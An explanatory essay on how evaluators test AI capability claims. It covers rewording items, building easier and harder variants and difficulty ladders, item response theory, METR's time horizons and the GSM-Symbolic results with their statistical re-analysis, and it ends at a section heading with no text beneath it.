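# Testing AI capability claims with easier, harder and altered versions of a task

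## What a capability claim says and why one score cannot settle it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a certain kind of task, such as adding two-digit numbers or finding bugs in code. It covers more than the problems in the test, so it always needs some argument beyond the test result. Evaluators check such claims by rewording the test problems, writing easier or harder ones, replacing old problems with new ones, or testing the system in conditions new to it. Each altered problem is a variant, and the original is its seed item.

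The usual evidence for a capability claim is a score on a benchmark, a standard test given to many systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of the classic form: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their simple example is MNIST, where the system has to identify handwritten digits in small grey images. Each image is one item, and the accuracy score is the share of items in the evaluation set that the system gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Benchmarks for language models often consist only of questions and an answer key, but the score is still usually a plain average over items.

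DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted this format in the late 1980s, after researchers had repeatedly promised machine translation or object recognition within a few years and failed to deliver. The agency could check results on a narrow problem with unseen test data. But people now use benchmark scores to support broad claims of the kind that the format replaced.

### Four claims that people rest on one score

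Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 arithmetic problems right. The narrowest claim is that it solved those 90 problems under that test's conditions, and almost nothing except a marking error could prove that claim wrong.

People who say a model can do a task usually mean that it can solve items of that kind, not just the ones it was tested on. To generalize from the tested items to new ones from the same source, the test items should be independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, breaks the first condition because the model may reproduce a stored answer. Generalizing from one benchmark to the whole task also requires evidence that scores hold up on other datasets and an argument that the benchmark represents the task.

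ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows that scores can support some claims better than others. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to a subtle distribution shift, a difference between the data or conditions on which a system was trained or first tested and those it now meets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which of two models classifies images better, but they advise caution about reading its scores as error rates that would hold elsewhere.

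A claim may also name a limit, such as that the model can add numbers of up to six digits. The 90% score cannot establish a limit because it doesn't show which sums the model got wrong. If the ten failures were the ten longest sums, the model has a limit and the evaluator can state it. If they were scattered among short and long sums, the model has some other weakness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines capability as a latent property of the system (one that nobody observes directly) that, together with an item's difficulty, predicts whether the system will succeed.

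Another claim is that the system does the task reliably. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item once and miss it on the next attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a model solves an item half the time and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is about 94% and pass^4 is about 6%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given problem within its computing budget. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, which lucky guessing is not enough to reach, the problem counts as reliably solvable. Where to set the higher threshold depends on the use. For a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be reason enough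 for concern.

A claim that a system cannot do something needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which competitors used 15 years of interviews with more than 4,200 families to try to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. They submitted 160 models, and all did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for a household's material hardship and 0.03 for a lay-off. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude this from the scores, one would have to show that the models were diverse enough, that the dataset was large enough, and that the interviews had recorded the facts that matter, since a poor survey could also make every model fail.

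### Capability and performance

It is hard to show that a single AI system lacks an ability, because the system may have it and still fail a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Someone without the ability might also sort every vase correctly, because he has seen them all before with their labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

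On one conditional account, a model can do a task if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the range of problems, the model's output is correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for sampling words, and the rest of the harness, which is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a test. The model lacks the capability only if no set of conditions yields reliable success, and no evaluator can try every set.

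This is why evaluators put work into elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give by means of prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two effects of such work. Worked examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the intended task in the first place. A prompt that leads it to write out intermediate steps raises the chance of success once it does attempt it. (A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write out long intermediate work before it answers, with or without such a prompt.)

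The two philosophers give a behavioural test for whether a model "tried" to do a task, so the word need not imply a mind. A model's output is directed at a task if it changes when the evaluator alters something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If the output is directed at adding, it should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would get the original sum right but would still answer 57 after the change to 24, so its success is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers should be treated the same way. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on those pairs would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

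The paper discusses several weaknesses in the account. It is unclear how much an item must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator has no irrelevant change to make. A harder case is a model whose safety training worked so perfectly that it would never attempt to write hate speech under any prompt. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. The paper suggests also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it by which it would do the task. For a text model, availability is determined by the probability that it produces the relevant text.

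None of this tells an evaluator how to turn a column of right and wrong answers into an estimate of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score already presupposes a theory of how to do so, usually an unstated one. A plain average fits classical test theory, in which

observed score = true score + random error,

and every item is equally informative. Item response theory, which comes from the testing of people, makes the probability of a right answer depend on the item:

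P(correct) = σ(aθ − b).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how strongly the item depends on that ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. In these theories, "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer does not show which skill is missing.

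All these theories treat errors as random noise. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is tolerable for people but wrong for AI systems, whose results shift systematically with phrasing, sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. If a benchmark phrases each question only one way, its results mix the effect of the phrasing with the model's ability, and averaging over that one phrasing cannot separate them. As a demonstration, they ran seven small open models on eight tasks with several wordings per question. The average scores and the item response estimates mostly ranked the models alike. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them because its questions were easier.

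Many engineers would say that a benchmark is a quick tool for comparing versions of a system and needs no theory of capability. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but they object when somebody later quotes the same score as evidence of general progress.

### A hundred trials and a thousand trivial ones

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent, a program that moves through an environment, has to reach a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 trials in which the reward lies directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes them all, its score rises from 50% to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100), although it navigates exactly as well as before. If the evaluator had added 1,000 impossible trials instead, the same agent would have scored under 5%.

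The average depends on both the agent and the mixture of items, which the test's builders chose. Reporting the results separately by difficulty removes this distortion. The agent passes 50% of the original trials and 100% of the trivial ones, and another thousand trivial trials would change neither figure. The original 50% may itself need splitting, since the agent could have passed every short route and failed every long one. Burnell and colleagues therefore plot success rate against difficulty and look for the level at which the curve falls. Adding items at one level does not move that point, provided the measure of difficulty is sound.

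One analysis of results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs solve tasks modelled on tests of animal cognition, covered 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent has to fetch a reward in an open arena. Features such as the reward's size, its distance, and whether it is in front of the agent or behind it ought to affect difficulty, but its colour and whether it is on the left or the right ought not to. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so its failures were predictable. Sparklemotion's failures followed no clear pattern of size or distance, but it was noticeably better at rewards on its left than on its right. This is an example of brittleness, which means failing after a change that should not matter to a system with the claimed capability.

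The breakdown also showed that most rewards lay 20 to 35 units away and none lay 5 to 10 units away, so the results contain no direct evidence about how any agent performs at 5 to 10 units. Burnell and colleagues also propose a summary number. They sort the items into cells by their features, take the success rate in each cell, and average those rates, so that a cell with many items counts no more than a cell with few. Adding more items of the same kind then doesn't inflate the summary, but it still depends on which kinds of items the test includes. If the navigation example had one cell for the original trials and one for the trivial ones, adding the trivial cell would raise the summary from 50% to 75%, however many trivial trials there were. It seems safer to publish the rates for each level of difficulty alongside any single number.

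### Four ways to vary a task

Evaluators can vary a task in four main ways, each suited to a different doubt about a score. Small edits test whether success depends on the task or on incidental features of the text. A solution-preserving edit changes wording, names or numbers but not the method of solution. For example, "23 + 34" can become "the sum of 23 and 34", or "24 + 34", which has a different answer but still calls for addition. A solution-changing edit is equally small but makes the old method give a wrong answer, as when a minus sign replaces the plus. A system that still adds has probably responded to the familiar look of the problem.

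Easier versions test whether a system that succeeds on hard items also succeeds on the simpler ones a person would expect it to handle. If a system adds six-digit numbers but makes mistakes on two-digit ones, the claim that it can add "up to six digits" is false as stated, whatever its average score. Harder versions show where success ends and whether it declines gradually or stops at once. To find this out, evaluators build a difficulty ladder, a series of versions of one task ordered from easy to hard by a stated measure.

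Unfamiliar material helps show whether an ability extends beyond what the system has met before. The evaluator may write new items that cannot have been in the training data, to check for contamination, or keep the task and change the conditions around it, to check for the effects of distribution shift. It helps to make these changes separately, because if a system fails on new items in a new format with tools it has never used, the result alone will not show why.

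## What makes one version of a task harder than another

To build a difficulty ladder, an evaluator has to order versions of a task by difficulty before knowing how the system under test will do on them. Six-digit addition is harder than two-digit addition, but few tasks have such an obvious order. Evaluators can grade difficulty by counting a feature of the problem, such as digits, by measuring how well people or other models do on it, or by rating the abilities it requires. These methods often rank the same items differently, so a statement like "the model fails on the hard items" means little unless the evaluator says how they graded difficulty.

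### Counting steps, disks or clauses

The simplest way to grade difficulty is by a structural parameter, a number that the evaluator sets when writing the item, such as the digits in a sum, the clauses in a logic problem or the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 63 for six and 1,023 for ten. A short program can produce new items at any level, and the level doesn't depend on who takes the test.

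But a structural parameter measures the size of a problem or its solution, which may have little to do with how hard the solution is to find. For example, adding a clause to a logic puzzle makes it longer, but may also make it easier by ruling out half the possible answers.

A task with a longer solution can require less search, as the Tower of Hanoi and the 8-puzzle show. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves, while the six-disk Tower needs 63. Yet the Tower requires no search. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and on every even-numbered move makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. No rule that short gives the shortest solution to an 8-puzzle. The solver has to look ahead through possible sequences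 of moves among 181,440 reachable positions, while the six-disk Tower has only 729. A model that solved the 8-puzzle but failed on the six-disk Tower would have failed the harder task if difficulty is measured by solution length, but the easier one if it is measured by search.

### Difficulty inferred from models' results

Item response theory needs no prior idea of what makes an item hard, because it infers difficulty from the results. With ability θ and difficulty b placed on the same scale, the formula given earlier for the chance of a right answer becomes

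P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

When a = 1, a model with θ = 2 succeeds 88% of the time on an item with b = 0, 50% on one with b = 2 and 12% on one with b = 4. When a = 2, the rates are 98%, 50% and 2%.

The evaluator estimates each model's ability θ and each item's difficulty b together. This requires a table of right and wrong answers from many models on many items, and a program that searches for the values that make the table most probable. An item that only the strongest models solve gets a high b. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

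This grading takes little extra work once the results exist, and it reflects which items models fail, whether or not anyone can explain why. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the resulting parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks went into the table. For example, if every model in the pool had seen a famous puzzle in training, the puzzle would get a low b, which would rise if models that had never seen it were added. The grading is also somewhat circular when b comes from models much like the one under test, because saying that the model fails on difficult items is then close to saying that it fails where similar models fail.

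### Human time and METR's time horizon

The share of people who solve an item can measure its difficulty independently of models. It also helps to identify items that are hard only for machines. Sung (2025) proposes a measure called AdvScore for this purpose. Adversarial datasets, which are collections of items meant to be hard for models but not for people, can go out of date as models improve, so AdvScore accounts for both people's and models' abilities.

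For long tasks, the time people take is a better guide to difficulty than the share who succeed. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, hires people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve of success against task length. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

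The curve, as METR (2026) gives it in a note on its modelling assumptions, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the slope. It has the same form as the item response formula, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The difference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, points out, is that the difficulties come from human times and not from the models' own results.

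Anyone who has two of a model's horizons can work out its slope. On METR's original suite of tasks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the expression β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. In minutes,

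β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58.

With this slope, each doubling of the human time cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would have about a 40% chance of success on a task that takes humans 9 hours 38 minutes, twice the 50% horizon, and about a 60% chance on one that takes 2 hours 24 minutes. If the slope were 1, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. The 50% horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a task one could give the model with some confidence.

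The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. That may be right, but a shallow slope can also come from a few failures on very short tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit flattens to accommodate them, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. METR tested this on the later Claude Opus 4.6 by refitting the curve as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all curves slightly too shallow until 3 March 2026. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so its slope of 0.58 is probably a little low. In METR's cross-validation (which tests a fit on tasks left out of it), a single slope for all models predicted results better than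 a separate slope for each, so much of the apparent difference in slope between models may be noise.

### How well human time tracks difficulty for AI

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite lack a valid measured time.

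Timing people more accurately would solve only part of the problem, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On most of these tasks, then, its chance of success was not close to 50%.

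Nguyen and Fithian looked for this kind of mismatch across the whole suite. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line in log time. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve was nearly flat, so a task that takes people half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that takes them a few minutes. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did, with the largest improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly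 agreed, so the flat stretch affects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

The link between human time and AI success can be even weaker outside software. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study in which human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

A task's difficulty depends on the kind of work as well as its length, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Human time alone cannot explain the spread between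 activities unless the monitoring tasks were also far shorter.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that an AI can handle. In OpenAI's figures, AI has an even chance of success on tasks of around two hours, far below the 12 hours that METR gave Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier. But the two sets of tasks are very different. METR describes its own as much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can check success. Agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's figures therefore don't refute a horizon measured on METR's suite, but they are a good reason not to apply it to research jobs.

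### Too few long tasks for the newest models

A ladder also stops being useful when a model reaches the top of it. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old one. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Even so, the suite has no task longer than about 30 hours and not many near that length, so a handful of items can move the result for a strong model. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

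In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. At that point the suite could no longer show how far ahead a new model was.

METR's latest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

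Longer tasks can measure more capable systems, but they are also the hardest to time, since few people will spend weeks on a test item. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may become flat or steep again beyond the present range of task lengths, and that checks which assume a straight line would not detect this. A 50% horizon is also harder to define on open-ended work, because somebody has to judge what counts as success.

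### Rating what an item demands

The gradings so far all give each item one number, but the general-scales method of Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) rates an item's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual the item is, and volume, which is how much of it there is.

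Each scale has levels from 0 (no demand) to 4, plus a top band of "5 or above". A rubric describes each level and gives three example items for it. In the Sally-Anne test from psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. This test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

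A language model rates each item on one scale at a time, with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers checked its levels against those of human raters. The model gave 289,944 ratings to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing a small subset of a benchmark to test on, later used 16 of the scales, with GPT-4o as the rater.

To profile a model, the evaluator runs it on the annotated items and plots its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. Each curve gives an estimate of one ability, and the 18 estimates make up the ability profile. The profile doesn't use other models' results, so adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change it, whereas item response estimates can change.

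Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with a four-scale example, in which a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because the item demands level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. A variant that lowers the second demand to 1 and leaves the others alone would test that explanation. The model should pass the variant, and if it still fails, the explanation was wrong.

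To predict success on new items, the researchers recommend a trained predictor, which they call an assessor. It learns from the model's past results to estimate the chance of success from an item's demand levels. In tests on 15 language models, it did better than a fine-tuned language model or predictors based on numerical encodings of the text. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not met in training. This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to know whether a score will carry over to new items, though the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

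The volume scale accounts for items that are harder only because they contain more of the same work. Suppose a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time. If an item contains ten such additions and is marked correct only when all ten are right, the success rate drops to about 60%, assuming that the errors are independent. The item is harder but requires no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and warn that it leads people to underestimate what a model can do. METR similarly says that 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Guessing distorts results in the other direction, because fewer answer options make an item easier without changing what it demands. Zhou and colleagues therefore record separately how hard each item is to guess.

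Demand ratings can also be incomplete or wrong. The rubrics describe demands that people recognise, and a model that rates items may misjudge the ones that it or related models cannot solve. The ratings also should not change when someone rewords an item without altering the problem, so they cannot predict failures caused by wording alone. This can be useful, because if a model passes one of two variants with the same demands and reliably fails the other, the evaluator can look for a cause other than difficulty.

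### What happens when models choose the hard items

Many harder benchmarks come about without any explicit grading. Their builders run existing models on a large pool of items and keep those that the models get wrong. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show why a score on such a set is hard to compare with a score on the original one. An overall score is a weighted sum,

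overall accuracy = Σ p(h) × accuracy at difficulty h,

where p(h) is the share of items at difficulty h. Adding hard items therefore lowers the score of an unchanged model, just as the impossible trials did in the navigation example.

They built such sets from collections of small images and graded each image by the average error of earlier systems. One harder version of CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, combined ordinary images and the hardest available ones in equal parts. A convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, trained on this mixture and scored 69.05% on test images drawn from it. The same network scored 76.69% on the original distribution, close to the 77.11% scored by a network trained on ordinary images, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the harder mix of test images.

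The result was different for a simpler network. It scored 43.24% when trained and tested on ordinary images, and 26.60% when trained and tested on the harder mixture. But when trained on the mixture and tested on ordinary images, it scored only 33.84%. So over half of the fall occurred because training on the mixture made the network worse at the original task, and the rest occurred because the test items were harder. The first two scores alone would not have been enough to separate these effects.

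Reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty separates them and also lets the evaluator estimate the original score. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues took the convolutional network's accuracy at each level on the harder set, weighted the levels as in the original set, and got 76.42%, close to the measured 76.69%. The method works only if the items selected within each level are a fair sample of the original items at that level. When the researchers also evened out the classes among the hard images of FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, the estimate for the simpler network was 78.75%, against a measured 74.97%.

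Selecting items that models fail can easily break this condition. If those models are bad at negation, the new set will contain many negated sentences, and a low score may reflect trouble with negation more than general difficulty. Weighting by difficulty can't correct this, because the hard items in the new set differ in kind from those in the original. Chance can also lower the score. Suppose a model solves each item half the time. If an evaluator keeps only the items the model fails on its first attempt and reports those same attempts, the model scores zero on items where a fresh run would average 50%.

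## Small edits that should not change the result, and small edits that should

A phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes of a call and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. If the phone is in a hotel room instead, the call still costs $31. If the first rate rises to $0.80, the call costs $33, but the calculation has the same form. Both edits are solution-preserving. In a solution-changing edit, any call longer than ten minutes might cost $0.50 for every minute, including the first ten. Only a few words have changed, but the right answer is now 60 × 0.50 = $30, and anyone who follows the old method will still get $31.

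After an edit that changes the solution, a wrong answer helps show what went wrong. An answer of $31 suggests that the model used the old method, while $29 looks more like an arithmetic mistake.

### A hundred problems in fifty versions

The best-known test with solution-preserving edits is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple. It builds on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. The researchers picked 100 of its 1,319 test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing names, objects and numbers with variables. They set a range of values for each variable and added conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as requiring a division to come out to a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test,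 or 5,000 questions in all.

The researchers manually reviewed ten samples from each template, and reviewed again any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models generated the most probable next word wherever the settings allowed.

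The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the 50 versions of the test was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 of the 25 models for which the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and also proposed a broader one, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally.

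They then made longer versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the calculation, and another set with an extra clause that should not affect it. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
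| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Models with higher scores on the original questions mostly lost less accuracy on the variants. But near the top of the scale, the original score is a poor predictor of that loss. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both got 95 of the 100 original questions right, but their scores were almost 16 points apart on versions with two extra clauses.

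The irrelevant clauses had by far the largest effect. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell 67 points compared with the original questions, or 63 compared with the ordinary variants, and this is the drop of "up to 65%" for which the study became famous. The stronger models did not recover their earlier scores even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the extra clause.

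These figures all come from models from 2024 or earlier, but people still cite them as evidence about language models in general. Two later pieces of work re-examined them, one on the ordinary variants and the other on the irrelevant clauses.

### Which drops are larger than chance

To show that the drop on the ordinary variants was real, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare the 50 scores on the variants with the single score on the originals. That test treats the score on the originals as exact, but the 100 originals are a small sample, and one lucky answer moves the score by a percentage point. After critics objected, the researchers added a discussion to the paper in which they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

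They also defended their own assumptions. Suppose a pupil takes a test of ten primary-school and ten secondary-school questions, and always solves the first ten and never the others. The pupil scores 50%, but treating every answer as a coin toss would be misleading. Similarly, they argued, a true reasoner who solves a question should solve every renamed copy of it, so variation among the copies is evidence of something other than true reasoning. This is a reasonable description of an ideal, but it does not establish whether a model's average score fell on the variants, which was the paper's more prominent claim.

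Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, put that claim to a more suitable test. They reran 20 of the open models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and fitted a mixed-effects model to the results of each. This is a regression that separates the effect of interest from differences between the questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uⱼ

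Here p is the chance of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The last term, uⱼ, is the random intercept, which measures how much easier or harder template j is than average. An original and its 50 variants share the same uⱼ, so the regression doesn't count 50 versions of one easy problem as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of the edits. Its exponential is an odds ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the variants lower the odds of a right answer.

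To estimate the margin of error, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They called an effect significant if its estimate fell on the opposite side of zero from the rest in fewer than 2.5% of the usable refits.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop, compared with ten in an earlier analysis that used a single fit per model. Twenty such tests would produce about one false alarm even if the edits had no effect. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%, with an odds ratio of 0.23. At that ratio, if phi-2 had a 50% chance of solving an original question, it would have about a 19% chance of solving a variant.

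Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and by 5.3 points on average across all 20, so it would be wrong to conclude that the edits affected only one model. If each model were equally likely to improve or decline, at least 19 would decline about once in 50,000 tries. However, the models all took the same test, so their results are not independent. If the original questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

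The rerun also corrected some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported one of the largest falls in their table for Gemma-7b, from 50% to 25.6%. Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. The original table lists the same average and spread on the variants for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7b. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so one of those entries was probably copied from the other.

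### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants were slightly harder in one respect, because their numbers were larger. Where the two sets differ most, the share of small numbers is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this possibility. They had kept the ranges close to the original values, and they found that 98.9% of the calculations Gemma2-9b-it wrote out were right on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the variants.

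That small difference adds up over the several calculations in a solution. If a solution has four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting every one right is 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. Arithmetic alone could therefore account for about 2 points of this model's 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

Długosz and colleagues added number size to their regression, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a question. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models that had shown a significant drop. After this addition, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight, and three of these four were among the models sensitive to large numbers.

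The size of the numbers explains a good part of the drop for some of these models but little of it for others. The odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 for gemma-2b. The gemma-2b drop therefore seems to have lost significance more because the margin of error touched zero than because the effect went away.

The researchers then tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. In two of them, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic. With the simpler of these two, phi-2 got 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants right, so its large drop disappeared. Apparently it could set up the new problems but often got the arithmetic wrong. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop was significant only with the original wording of the worked examples, and larger numbers didn't account for it. The researchers found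 no better explanation for these two models than patterns learned from the training data, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all models.

Some formats lowered scores more than any of the edits did. When the researchers reworded the worked examples, Llama-3-8B's score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, and it often returned no answer. For a user deciding how far to trust the model, this result is more useful than its 7.6-point drop on the variants.

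### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

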